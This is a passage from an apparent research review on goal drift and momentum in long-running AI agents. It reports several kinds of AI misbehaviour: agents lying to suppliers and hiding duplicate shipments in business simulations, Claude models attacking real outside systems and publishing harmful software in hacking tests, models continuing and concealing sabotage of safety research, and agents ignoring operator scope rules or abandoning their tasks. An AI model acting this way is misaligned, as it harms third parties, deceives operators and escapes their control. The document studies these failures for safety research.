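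Arike and colleagues report that the best agent kept to its assigned goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens, but that all four agents drifted to some degree. The amount of drift depended heavily on the prompt. With the plainer wording and profit as the goal, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was one of the two models that drifted most, with a drift score above 0.9.

### What made the early agents drift

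The drift after a long profit phase could have come from the transcript's length or its content. To separate the two, Arike and colleagues replaced the phase with a single message of the same length that repeated one token, and most of the drift disappeared. They then restored the messages to the agent but replaced its replies with random strings, and drift rose with the number of these replies. They concluded that the agents were continuing the pattern of their earlier replies, much as models do with many-shot examples.

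The researchers call this result only suggestive, because most of the correlations behind it were not statistically significant. Another problem is that an agent that copies random strings can't call its trading tools, so it gets the maximum drift score without favouring either goal. The test therefore measures how readily a model imitates its transcript rather than which goal it prefers.

An agent can also keep its goal by imitating its own earlier actions. After thirty correct trades in a row, for example, it can stick to the goal under pressure by making another trade like them. This may be why the emphatic prompt was enough when the goal stayed the same but not when it changed partway through.

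### Taking over a drifting agent's work

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the experiment with newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and the open model Qwen3-235B. They tested the Claude and Gemini models both with and without written reasoning before each action. Their score depends on what the agent owns at each step, so an agent that corrects itself can return to zero:

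*G*ₜ = 0.5 − 0.5 · (*S*ₜ − *M*ₜ) / *B*ₜ

Here *S*ₜ is the money in shares that serve the assigned goal, *M*ₜ is the money in shares that work against it, and *B*ₜ is the total budget. A fund with $35 million in the right shares and $15 million in the wrong ones scores 0.5 − 0.5 × 20/50, or 0.3. Money left in cash counts half as much as money in the wrong shares.

In the basic test, agents had to maximise profit for 30 steps while messages urged them to care about the environment. GPT-4o mini, the only older model, drifted from its goal. Drift in the other models stayed at zero apart from small fluctuations. A typical comment from Qwen was "my sole objective remains profit maximization".

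The researchers then took a 30-step run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted towards green investments, and had each newer model continue it for ten more steps. The goal in the system prompt was still to maximise profit. Qwen and the version of Gemini without reasoning adopted the drift and generally took it further. In one run, Qwen wrote of "our commitment to sustainability and renewable energy". The versions of Claude and Gemini with reasoning usually recognised the correct goal but struggled to act on it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to it.

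Qwen had the same weights and assigned goal in both tests, but it drifted from that goal after thirty steps of GPT-4o mini's trades and not after thirty steps of criticism. This is quite strong evidence that an agent's record of past actions can influence it more than arguments do. However, all the models continued the same GPT-4o mini run, and results varied a lot between reruns, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

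Whether an agent keeps its goal also depends on the task. In a second simulation by Menon and colleagues, the agent ordered the queue in a hospital emergency room and was told to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones, however ill they were. Of the models that took over from a GPT-4o mini agent under pressure, only Qwen still drifted notably. Menon and colleagues think this is mainly because ordering a queue is simpler than running a fund, with fewer tools and less room to interpret the instructions.

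### When the goal changes partway through

Menon and colleagues also repeated the goal-switching test with low emissions as the first goal and profit as the second. The newer models consistently identified when to switch. Most showed little drift by the end, but Qwen and both versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 still had trouble.

Recovery was harder when GPT-4o mini had done the first phase and then continued for ten steps after it should have switched. After a 16-step first phase, only GPT-5.1 and the reasoning version of Gemini consistently got back to zero within ten steps, and after a 32-step first phase, only GPT-5.1 did.

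The agents that failed mostly still followed their goal when buying, putting each quarter's new money into the most profitable shares, but they didn't sell the green shares they already held. Suppose an agent inherits $40 million of green shares and puts $10 million of new money into the most profitable shares. Its score is 0.5 − 0.5 × (10 − 40)/50, or 0.8, which looks like severe drift even though every purchase was correct. In one transcript, Qwen named two green shares as prime candidates for sale, then kept them because it had "no explicit sell orders". Menon and colleagues count this as drift because the prompt explicitly told agents to use all their funds. Keeping the shares seems closer to excessive caution than to a preference for the environment.

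The goal-reversal test is cleaner. An agent pursued profit for 15 steps, and the researchers then changed the goal in its system prompt to minimising emissions, without announcing the change. The GPT and Gemini models reliably adopted the new goal at once, but Qwen and the non-reasoning version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit. With reasoning, Claude usually noticed the change, and in one run it wrote, "I've been doing the complete opposite of my mandate!"

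Qwen continued a green history despite an instruction to make profits in the takeover test, whereas here it continued a profitable history despite an instruction to be green. A tendency to carry on with whatever the transcript shows can explain both results, but a hidden preference for one of the goals can't.

Menon and colleagues designed the reversal test partly because models might trust their own past actions more than another model's. The test can't show whether they do, because no agent in it continued another model's history under the same conditions. These tests also don't show whether a model would continue seriously harmful conduct as readily, because buying the wrong shares in a simulation harms nobody.

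### Why obedient models could still drift

Agents might resist drift when they give the system prompt more authority than anything else in the context. Menon and colleagues tested this by demanding profit in the system prompt and low emissions in the user message directly after it. They then compared the results with those of the other experiments.

| Model | Followed the system prompt over the user | Adopted the reversed goal |
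|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini | in every run | reliably |
| Qwen3-235B | next most often | consistently failed |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, both versions | rarely | reliably |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning | rarely | consistently failed |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning | more often than without it | usually |

All four combinations occur, so obedience to the system prompt poorly predicts resistance to drift. When an operator and a user give conflicting orders, the model has to decide which to follow. When the system prompt conflicts with a history of trades, nobody has ordered the agent to continue that history. The agent has to notice that its trades don't match its instructions, and even a model that consistently prioritizes the operator's orders can miss this. Gemini seems to have deferred to the user while giving its own past trades little weight, and Qwen did the reverse.

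Clearer instructions helped GPT-5-mini but made little difference for the other models. When Menon and colleagues removed the sentence telling agents to reallocate money they had already invested, GPT-5-mini no longer recovered fully after a takeover.

### Breakdowns in runs of millions of tokens

The trading runs are short by current standards. The best-known test of longer runs is *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), a simulated vending machine business created at Andon Labs, a company that studies how AI agents run businesses. The agent starts with $500, pays a $2 daily fee, orders goods by email and sets prices. A typical run used about 25 million tokens, but the agent could see only the latest 30,000 at any time and had to rely on notes for anything older. *Vending-Bench* therefore tests long runs rather than long contexts.

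Every model failed at the task in some runs. Usually an agent assumed a delivery had arrived when it was still on its way, failed to stock the machine and then got sidetracked. In Claude 3.5 Sonnet's shortest run, the agent declared its business closed and then reported the daily fee to the FBI as a cybercrime. It said "The business is dead" and refused to continue its mission when an automated message instructed it to.

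Backlund and Petersson asked whether such breakdowns happen because the context fills up. They compared the average day each model stopped selling with the day its context became full.

| Model | Days until sales stopped | Days until the context was full |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 102 | 51 |
| o3-mini | 86 | 52 |
| GPT-4o mini | 71 | 57 |
| GPT-4o | 65 | 50 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 50 | 47 |
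| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 35 | 33 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 25 | 111 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 15 | 9 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 8 | 32 |

The correlation between the two columns is only 0.167, which the paper cites as evidence that length alone doesn't explain the breakdowns. But excluding one model, Gemini 2.0 Pro, raises the correlation to 0.81 across the remaining eight. Even a high correlation would be hard to interpret, because an agent that writes little each day will fill its context late and may also keep its business going for longer.

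The paper's other evidence better supports the claim that context length didn't determine when a run collapsed. A context stops growing once it is full, yet Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept selling for another 51 days on average after that point. Claude 3.5 Haiku stopped selling more than three weeks before its context was full, and agents also broke down with a context limit of 10,000 tokens. Length did seem to have some effect, since GPT-4o mini did worse with larger limits.

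The collapses also look more like the result of false beliefs than of abandoned goals, since there would have been nothing left to manage if the business really had failed. One Gemini 2.0 Flash agent gave up early in its run, but went back to selling after it noticed the date on a delivery email more than 800 messages later.

The current version, described in Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, lasts a full simulated year and adds dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and refund demands. Models produce 60 to 100 million tokens in a run. According to *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, software trims the context to 69,000 tokens, roughly a thousandth of that output. The best models keep using their tools at a steady rate all year, with no sign of getting worse. The GPT-6 models lead, with averages of about $15,500 for GPT-6 Astra and $14,400 for GPT-6 Sol. According to Epoch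 AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, Andon Labs thinks a strong human strategy could earn $63,000, far more than either model. For the best agents, keeping to the goal for a year no longer seems to be the main difficulty.

A low score doesn't show that an agent lost its goal. Claude Fable 5.2 came twelfth, and according to a Chinese news report, 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), it suspected all year that it was being tested, placed small orders and bargained weakly. Caution can also produce a good ranking. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports on Andon Labs' newest benchmark, in which three current models ran real businesses with real money. All 15 businesses lost money, and GPT-6.2 Astra came first without making a sale.

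The vending runs are more informative about trained values, because the assigned goal of making money gives an agent a reason to cheat. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the agent's context or its reasoning shows it made the figure up. By that standard, all three models lied to suppliers. On day 6 of one run, Claude Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a can of soda and told a rival supplier that it paid $1.00.

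A lie on day 6 comes too early to be the result of gradual erosion over a year. The model's trained disposition towards honesty seems to have been weak in haggling from the start. Opus 5.5 was much firmer about price-fixing. In games where several agents competed, it considered colluding about thirty times and rejected it every time, whereas its predecessor Opus 5 had proposed or joined a cartel in all six of its games. A model can therefore keep a trained disposition through many temptations in a long run, even when its prompt tells it to maximise profit. Grok 4.7 is more worrying because its notes included a policy of hiding duplicate shipments, which could guide its later steps. To find out whether long runs erode honesty, researchers would need to compare how often agents lie early and late in the year when the opportunities are similar.

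### Assigned goals and trained values

An agent may overlook an assigned goal, misread it, or lose it when software trims the transcript. Trained values don't depend on a passage of text, so an agent losing its assigned goal is weak evidence of how easily context could outweigh those values.

In the trading simulation, for example, nobody trained the models to care about a fictional fund's profits. When an agent stops maximising those profits, the only trained disposition it clearly goes against is its disposition to follow its operator's instructions. Goal drift is evidence about that disposition. But many of the agents that drifted after a takeover could still name the correct goal, which suggests that they were trying to follow their instructions and doing it badly.

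Losing an assigned goal can be a sign that a trained value is strong. An agent told to ignore emissions may start buying green shares after reading many messages about poisoned groundwater, because training made it care about harm. Arike and colleagues found more drift away from profit than towards it, but they couldn't tell whether the models preferred low emissions or the messages for that side were more persuasive. They also warn that their results concern goals set in prompts and might not apply to goals learned in training.

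An agent can also keep its assigned goal while setting a trained value aside, as Opus 5.5 did when it lied to get cheaper soda. A good score for goal adherence therefore doesn't guarantee that the agent's values are intact.

### Drift towards trained values

Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, tested whether agents drift towards values they already hold. They gave coding agents a rule that favoured one value over another, then had them complete 12 programming tasks in random order. One rule, for example, required the agent to pass on customer records without removing names, because the company needed complete data, while the opposite rule required it to anonymise every record. Other rules set security against speed, or against convenience, for example by requiring passwords in the source code.

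In half the experiments, the code files contained comments that argued against the rule. Some were mild suggestions from colleagues and others were stern notices about auditors and fines. A program checked the agent's code for violations, and a second model, Gemini 3 Flash, judged whether each violation was deliberate. Every combination had ten runs.

GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 drifted mostly toward protecting privacy and security. With the comments present, both often broke the rule against anonymising records, and GPT-5 mini went from never violating it to violating it almost every time. When the rule required anonymising, comments against it had almost no effect on either model. Both also increasingly refused to put passwords in the code as the run went on. When the rule required skipping a security check for speed, GPT-5 mini's deliberate violations rose from zero at the first task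 to 100 per cent by the ninth, while Haiku showed little drift.

xAI's Grok Code Fast 1 was the exception. Its only deliberate violations in the privacy experiments went the other way, when it passed on names and email addresses despite a rule that allowed no exceptions. It told the user openly that it had done this to preserve data for machine learning. Saebo and colleagues suggest that Grok may have had weaker safety training. If so, its drift could still be towards what training had taught it to favour.

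The comments are a weakness of the design. A notice that regulators have objected to raw customer data is new information, and it may look like a newer instruction from someone with authority. A careful human programmer would also hesitate to break the law just to follow an old rule. The arguments for privacy may also be better than the arguments for slightly more accurate data. So the asymmetry is consistent with agents being drawn toward their trained values, but it could partly reflect the quality of the reasons on each side.

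Pressure towards an ethical value doesn't always succeed, either. In the emergency room simulation, agents were told to rank patients by insurance while messages reported deaths and threatened criminal charges. Most of the newer models still followed the rule for 45 steps, except Gemini 2.5 Flash without reasoning and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning. Most models have presumably learned that a dying patient should come first, so their compliance shows that an explicit instruction can override a trained value for quite a long time.

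If agents do usually drift towards their trained values, that is reassuring in one respect, because it would mean that long runs weaken the influence of instructions faster than that of training. An agent should then be less likely to adopt a conclusion its training opposes, such as "finishing matters more than honesty", than one its training favours. But if training had left a model with a harmful priority, an operator's rule against acting on it might work at the start of a run and fail later. Attackers could also exploit good values. Saebo and colleagues point out that anyone who can edit the code could invent a security concern to make an agent disobey its operator.

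GPT-5 mini was trained both to follow instructions and to protect security, so its rise from zero to 100 per cent is also a change in which of these dispositions prevails. The rise didn't occur without the comments, so the number of steps alone didn't cause it. It could have come from comments accumulating in the context or from a few especially stern ones. Researchers could test this by showing a fresh session only the comment from the ninth task. If the fresh agent still follows the rule, the earlier comments must have contributed. Researchers could then remove all the comments from the long session and see whether the agent follows the rule again.

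## How an agent's own earlier conclusions shape what it does next

In the goal-drift experiments, researchers wrote most of the text that pushed agents away from their goals. In a real long run, much of what an agent reads is text it wrote itself, including its conclusions. That text is partly random, and an unlikely sentence early in the run becomes part of the context for everything after it.

### A model that learns from its own output

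A short calculation shows how far this effect could go. It is an idealization, and no real model fits it exactly. Take a model that behaves as a mixture of dispositions, where disposition *i* has weight *w*ᵢ and would write the text *x* next with probability *P*ᵢ(*x*). The model as a whole writes *x* with probability

*M*(*x*) = Σᵢ *w*ᵢ · *P*ᵢ(*x*)

It then reads what it wrote and revises the weights by Bayes' theorem:

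new *w*ᵢ = *w*ᵢ · *P*ᵢ(*x*) / *M*(*x*)

To find the average new weight, multiply each possible value by the chance of the text that leads to it, and add up the results:

average new *w*ᵢ = Σₓ *M*(*x*) · *w*ᵢ · *P*ᵢ(*x*) / *M*(*x*) = *w*ᵢ · Σₓ *P*ᵢ(*x*) = *w*ᵢ

The *M*(*x*) cancels, and the probabilities *P*ᵢ(*x*) add up to 1. So when the model reads its own output, the weight of each disposition stays the same on average.

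A model's mix of dispositions can shift greatly within a single run even if the average across runs stays the same. Suppose a model starts with 99 per cent weight on a careful disposition and 1 per cent on one that puts finishing first. The careful disposition produces a corner-cutting remark in 10 per cent of steps, and the finish-first disposition does so in 50 per cent. If the model makes such a remark at the first step, the finish-first weight rises from 1 to 4.8 per cent. Otherwise it falls to about 0.56 per cent. Because the weight stays between 0 and 1 and its average across runs doesn't change, it must eventually settle in each run, and it can settle only at 0 or 1 as long as the two dispositions write differently. For the average to stay at 1 per cent, the weight must settle at 1 in 1 per cent of runs, or about 100 in 10,000. In those runs, the finish-first disposition typically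 overtakes the careful one after about nine steps.

The runs turn out as if the model had drawn one disposition at the start of each and kept it. Corner-cutting remarks appear in 10.4 per cent of steps throughout, so a researcher who averaged over all the runs would see no drift. But by the end, the remarks appear in half the steps of 100 runs and a tenth of the steps of the other 9,900. A run also never reaches a point where it can no longer turn back. When the two dispositions have reached even odds, the run is as likely to return to making few such remarks as to end up making them half the time.

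Real runs break these assumptions. Tool results and messages come from outside, so they can raise or lower a disposition's weight in every run at once, as many-shot prompts do. Reinforcement learning trains a model to score well instead of predicting text, so the model's probabilities need not match any mixture. Runs would correct a drift if training rewarded self-correction, or continue it if training rewarded persistence. The calculation also assumes the model interprets evidence without bias. If it takes ambiguous evidence as support for its current conclusion, a disposition's small lead can grow without good reason, and many more than 100 runs could go wrong.

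### Four incidents with real systems

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during tests of hacking ability. In each test, the model had to find a hidden piece of text belonging to a fictional company. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to it. The incidents involved seven runs, each with one instance working alone for roughly 10 to 34 hours.

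| Model | How it explained the real systems | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | the internet it had reached was simulated | the session timed out |
| An internal research model | it was inside a replica of the whole internet | it recognised a real company and stopped |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | the company was real but part of the exercise | it lost access |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | the machines belonged to the exercise | it ran out of tokens |

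The most serious case involved Mythos 5, which published harmful software in a public repository. Fifteen outside machines installed it, and the model then used what it obtained to enter a security company's database. In July, Anthropic said the models seemed to attack real targets because they believed the targets were part of the simulation. By September, it had decided that this explanation relied too heavily on what Claude said it believed, and that the models' reasoning was biased towards concluding that the internet was simulated.

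### How earlier context changed the reading of evidence

The main support for that claim is a comparison between Mythos 5 and fresh instances of itself. Anthropic showed the fresh instances each tool output from the run separately, without the earlier context, and asked whether it came from a real or a simulated system. They judged 79 per cent of the outputs to be signs of a real system. During the run, Mythos 5 clearly recognised such a sign only three times, in about 1 per cent of its actions. It described the outputs as part of a simulation in 72 per cent of its actions and didn't address the question in the remaining 27 per cent.

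The comparison is a little unfair, because the researchers asked the fresh instances a direct question, while Mythos 5 had to raise it unprompted. This difference can't explain much of the gap, because even when Mythos 5 did take a position, it chose "real" less than 2 per cent of the time.

A bigger difficulty is that the fresh instances apparently hadn't read the prompt, which said there was no internet access. A reader who trusts that statement should need more evidence to conclude otherwise. If the statement made a real internet a thousand times less likely than a simulated one, and each independent sign of reality were twice as likely on the real internet, ten signs would bring the odds back to about even. Mythos 5 took nearly 1,900 actions. The signs weren't fully independent, since one very elaborate simulation could explain many of them, but the prompt alone doesn't seem to justify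 never changing its mind. Fresh instances that had also seen the prompt would have been a cleaner control.

Anthropic also paused copies of the transcript at many points and asked whether the model's actions might affect real systems. Shortly after Mythos 5 committed to its plan, at around action 70, it acknowledged that they might in about 88 per cent of answers. The rate fell to about 15 per cent by action 250 and was near zero when the model published the package, at around action 1,400, even though evidence that the internet was real kept arriving. It recovered to about 30 per cent only after a second compaction.

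The internal research model took the question more seriously, spending about 50,000 tokens testing whether the internet was real before concluding that it was in a replica. Fresh instances judged that 66 per cent of the evidence from that period pointed to a real system, whereas the model had judged 31 per cent that way at the time. When Anthropic replayed the period, the model reached the same wrong conclusion in 75 per cent of reruns. Runs from one starting point therefore settled on different conclusions, as in the idealized calculation, but most went against the weight of the evidence.

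A written conclusion can also mislead another model that reads it. When Anthropic ran one of its monitoring systems on the Mythos 5 transcript, the monitor flagged only about 1 per cent of actions. It flagged about 50 per cent when the model's reasoning was removed. The monitor had apparently accepted the model's argument that everything was simulated.

### What changed the models' actions

Anthropic tested whether a model's bias in reading evidence affects what it does. The researchers used resampling, which means rerunning a model many times from one point in a transcript, sometimes with the text edited. They added signs that the systems were real at the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan. The share of reruns in which the model said the systems might be real rose from about 11 to 88 per cent, but it went ahead in about 45 per cent of reruns with or without the added signs.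 In one rerun, it noted that the system looked real and wrote "proceeding regardless".

A much blunter piece of evidence, one added line stating that the machine was live on the public internet, did stop Mythos 5 from carrying out the original plan in every rerun, although in 22 per cent of them it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

Claude Opus 4.7 already thought the company was real, so further signs of that made no difference. It acted against the company in roughly two thirds of reruns with or without them. A notice that access was not permitted reduced this to 23 per cent, and nearly all of those cases involved only reading. A direct note from the operator stopped the behaviour completely. The model had questioned its authorisation in only 1.5 per cent of reruns, but when researchers asked who had authorised it, it always conceded that nobody had.

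Anthropic then inserted into the Mythos 5 transcript a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. How well it worked depended on how much the model had done since.

| Model's turns after the reminder | Reruns in which it stopped | Log-odds of stopping |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | +2.2 |
| 1 | 55% | +0.2 |
| 2 | 45% | −0.2 |
| 3 | 40% | −0.4 |

Without a reminder, the model never stopped. Anthropic calls this a "momentum effect" and saw the same pattern in the other two incidents it studied in depth. The first turn after the reminder lowered the log-odds by 2.0, and the next two lowered them by only 0.6 combined.

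The intervening turns presumably came from the original transcript, which had no reminder. If so, Mythos 5 was reading a history in which it had seen the rule and carried on anyway. In the idealized calculation, that is evidence of a disposition to ignore such rules, and the first violation provides most of that evidence. Such a history would be fairly rare in practice, because nine out of ten runs would have stopped immediately. Anthropic also doesn't report a control with three turns of harmless text, so some of the decline could be because the reminder was no longer the latest message.

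### The model that stopped by itself

At action 1,238, the internal research model recognised the name of a real company, declared it out of scope and ended its attack. When Anthropic reran the model from that point for up to ten actions, it backed off in only 5.5 per cent of cases. The original run alone is therefore not good evidence that a model eventually returns to its trained values.

How often the model backed off depended on what it had just read or written. It never backed off when the company name was fictional. The researchers also tried prefills, pieces of text placed in a model's history as if the model had written them. After a neutral prefill, the model backed off 14 per cent of the time. A single prefilled sentence stating that the internet was simulated could reduce this to zero, and one stating that the situation was real could raise it to 100 per cent.

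A low stopping rate could still be enough to end most long runs. If each stretch of ten actions gave an independent 5.5 per cent chance of stopping, half of all runs would stop within about 120 actions. But if the same conclusion kept shaping every decision, a run that had failed to stop once would probably keep going. Anthropic says it doesn't know which is closer to the truth, and the five-premise argument depends on this same unresolved question about repeated checks.

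Anthropic edited the instructions to let the model end the task without penalty if the environment had failed. In every rerun with this change, the model gave up within four turns of finding its target offline. In the real incident, the early version of Opus 4.6 broke its own target by accident and then tried to abort the task eight times, but the command didn't work.

### Whether trained recklessness explains both belief and action

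The model's conclusion that it was in a simulation may have influenced its actions less than it seems. Training could have made Mythos 5 so reckless that it would have continued the task anyway, and "this is a simulation" was just a convenient thing to write. In that case, the weights caused both the belief and the actions, and the long context matters much less.

Adding signs that the environment was real changed what Mythos 5 said much more than what it did. When the model admitted in follow-up questions that there was some chance of real harm, Anthropic asked why it was continuing. It then claimed to be certain that everything was simulated in 56 per cent of cases, and stopped or scaled back in only 7 per cent. It admitted possible harm 27 per cent of the time in what it believed was a private note, compared with 13 per cent otherwise. Tools that translate a model's internal activations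 into words picked up hints that the systems were real at 44 of the 234 actions where the model called its surroundings simulated. These tools can produce false results, and Anthropic treats their output as weak evidence.

More important, Mythos 5 did similar things in new runs that didn't start from the incident transcript. Anthropic built a simulated version of the exercise that could be solved only by going outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82 per cent of 150 runs, compared with 31 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and 33 per cent for Claude Mythos 5.1. An automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour, so the differences between models are more informative than the rates.

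Training is also a plausible cause. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of them with exercises that rewarded it for accepting that a task was impossible. Anthropic released the other version, which it expected users to prefer, and now considers that choice a mistake. On a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where 1 is best, a version trained with a broader set of these exercises averaged about 2.8, and the released model averaged about 4.1. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, also concluded that a model's tendency to cheat in tests depends substantially on how developers trained it. In the July 2026 incident at UK AISI, Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 out-of-scope actions.

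Recklessness can't be the whole explanation, however. A model that simply didn't care would have gone ahead regardless, but changing a few words in the context changed what the same weights did. A blunt statement that the machine was real stopped the original plan, and a fresh reminder of the rules stopped nine in ten reruns. In the simulated exercise, too, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions only when it had written that the systems, or at least the people, weren't real.

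Reruns of the incident transcripts with other models show that both a model's weights and the preceding transcript affect what it does next. At the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan, it held back about 23 per cent of the time, Mythos 5.1 about 85 per cent and Opus 5 always. The history was identical, so this large difference came from the weights. But at the point where the internal research model turned to its neighbours' systems, Opus 5 almost never held back. By then the transcript contained a long argument that everything around the model was a replica, which may have been more persuasive than the reasoning in the Mythos 5 transcript.

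It seems most likely that training left Mythos 5 far too willing to continue, and that the conclusions it reached in context then removed the usual reasons to stop. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raised the company's rating of the risk that misalignment will cause catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after the incidents.

### Placing a model in a history of misbehaviour

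Incidents are rare and messy, so researchers also create bad histories deliberately. Menon and colleagues used a weaker agent's drifting trades, which harmed no one. UK AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* describes a higher-stakes version, in which models worked as research agents inside an AI company across 297 scenarios. None of the models sabotaged the research when they started from scratch. In other tests, they took over a history, written by another model, in which the agent had already begun to sabotage the research. The testers recorded whether the model raised and corrected the problem or actively continued the sabotage.

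Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 contains a second set of results from the institute, from July 2026.

| Model | Continued sabotage, first test | Continued sabotage, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3% | not tested |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4% | not tested |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7% | 1.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% | 0.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | not tested | 0.8% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | not tested | 13.6% |
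| Claude Opus 5 | not tested | 0.1% |

The two columns aren't directly comparable. Between the tests, the institute made its scenarios more realistic and replaced early snapshots of some models with the released versions, so the fall for Mythos Preview doesn't show that the model improved. In the July test, Opus 5 continued the sabotage in only 2 of 1,482 samples, far less often than Mythos 5.

Models that continue sabotage from earlier in a run may also hide it. In the first test, when Mythos Preview continued a history that included reasoning about sabotage, it presented its work as benign in 65 per cent of cases, compared with 5 to 8 per cent for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. In the July test, reasoning and output did not match in 15.6 per cent of samples for Mythos 5 and 1.6 per cent for Opus 5.

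Anthropic's audits measure something similar across a wider range of behaviour by inserting harmful turns, written in the model's voice, into a conversation. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 reports that Mythos 5 was about as susceptible to these inserted turns as Sonnet 4.6, and more so than Mythos Preview or Opus 4.8. The audits also score whether a model discloses its own earlier bad or lazy behaviour. Anthropic found that Opus 5 was much better at this than recent models, though its confessions were sometimes overdramatic.

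Opus 5 almost never continued open sabotage, yet it nearly always went along with the internal research model's attack. The agent in the sabotage tests has shown that it intends harm, so a model that values honesty can see what is wrong, whereas the agent in the attack has argued at length, apparently in good faith, that nobody can be harmed. An earlier conclusion may be most dangerous when it makes a bad action look acceptable, because the model's values then give it no reason to object. The two tests differ in too many other ways to prove this, but it would be easy to check by giving the model the same history with and without the agent's argument.

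### Whether models notice that they didn't write the history

All of these tests assume that a model treats the inserted history as its own. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*. They asked models simple preference questions, such as whether they prefer indie or blockbuster games, and kept only those that a model answered the same way across seven wordings. They then inserted text that argued for the opposite answer, as reasoning, as the start of a reply or as a complete earlier turn. They measured detection, which is whether the model says, when asked, that the text isn't its own, and resistance, which is whether it returns to its usual preference.

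Claude Opus 4.5 detected between 9 and 35 per cent of the opposing insertions, depending on their position, and never disowned unaltered text. When asked in the most effective way, it detected 95 per cent of the altered reasoning. Whether it detected an insertion was almost unrelated to whether it resisted it. When the inserted text began its reply, Opus 4.5 recognised the text as foreign but still followed it in 28 per cent of cases. When the text was a complete earlier turn, it returned to its own preference without noticing the insertion, also in 28 per cent of cases.

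The experiment also comes close to directly testing the fourth premise, that later steps treat conclusions as settled. Opus 4.5 resisted the altered reasoning 48.6 per cent of the time, so one short passage overturned a stable, trained preference in about half of cases, which is right at the cut-off for strength. The choice between kinds of game has low stakes, and developers don't train models to defend it, but the passage had this effect without any long context.

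In histories of serious misbehaviour, Opus 4.5 said that 88 per cent of the earlier messages weren't its own. This figure has no control, because transcripts in which Opus 4.5 really misbehaved are hard to obtain. Without them, researchers can't tell how often it disowns its own bad conduct. It could plausibly do so often, since Claude Opus 4.6 disowned most of its own successful work on programming tasks as well as other models' work. Some models also rely on superficial clues. Testing software had left hidden formatting tags in messages from GPT-5.2, and Opus 4.5 mentioned them as a sign of who wrote the text. Removing the tags changed the results substantially.

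The results of a continuation test could be distorted if the model recognizes that it didn't write the history it was given. It may find it easy to reject sabotage it knows another author wrote, but might still defend a plan it had made itself, so the reported rates would be too low. It could also carry on because it takes the strange history as a request to play along, which would make the rates too high. UK AISI adds that all the models it tested could tell its scenarios from real use when asked. The original incidents don't have the problem of foreign text, since the models wrote those histories themselves, but it affects the reruns with edited text and those in which one Claude model took over from another.

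### Changed values, changed beliefs or commitment to a task

Real incidents now closely resemble the first section's invented example of an agent that deletes files because it thinks a company's network is a simulation. Like that example, they mostly fail the strength test, because a model whose priorities had changed would have kept going after the researchers clarified the situation. Mythos 5 abandoned its original plan and the internal research model stopped once the researchers removed any doubt about the facts. Opus 4.7 stopped once they settled the question of permission.

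Anthropic also asked the internal research model whether it would take its next step if it knew for certain that the target was real. It said no in 225 of 300 responses, but in 210 of those it continued with the task, usually by arguing that the target was simulated or by narrowing what it planned to do. It still rejected harm to real people in principle, but it didn't apply that principle because it had concluded that the target wasn't real.

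Mythos 5 often went ahead after saying that the systems might be real, so false belief doesn't fully explain its behaviour. It also shows a tolerance for risk that its developers didn't want. But the model was also reckless in newly started exercises, so there is no sign that the long run created that tolerance. To test whether it did, researchers could tell the model, either in a fresh session or late in a long one, that a target has a 50 per cent chance of being real, and compare what it does.

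Commitment to the task explains much of the rest. When Anthropic showed the internal research model only clear evidence that the internet was real, the model never attacked the real targets, but it always started looking for simulated ones. When it had permission to quit, it did. An agent committed to its task keeps looking for an acceptable way to finish, and it can find one by reading the evidence in a biased way.

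The momentum effect is the best candidate for a real change in priorities. Mythos 5 obeyed the rule less than half as often after three more turns of its own activity, even though the rule was explicit and the weights were the same. That meets the cut-off for strength in one narrow conflict, between an operator's limit and a plan already under way. The effect has little resistance, since repeating the reminder as the latest message would presumably bring compliance back to 90 per cent. Nobody has tested its reach, for instance by asking Mythos 5 late in such a run to respect a limit in an unrelated task.

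## What survives when a full context is summarised or a run ends

Mythos 5 responded less to a reminder as more of its own work accumulated after the reminder. In a run of several days, software eventually replaces most of that work with a summary, and a conclusion lasts only if something in the new context leads the model back to it. A specific decision tests this better than the changed manner in Ding and colleagues' coding sessions, because ordinary work doesn't automatically recreate the decision.

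### One decision, rerun from just before compaction

In *Wait...what was I doing?*, Woolford and Suzuki (2026) followed a decision they had come across in a coding session rather than one they had designed. An open model, Qwen3.8-27B, was working for a simulated user in Pi, an open-source harness for coding agents. Text that the user copied from Pi with the mouse picked up stray line breaks and spaces, and the user asked whether an add-on could fix this.

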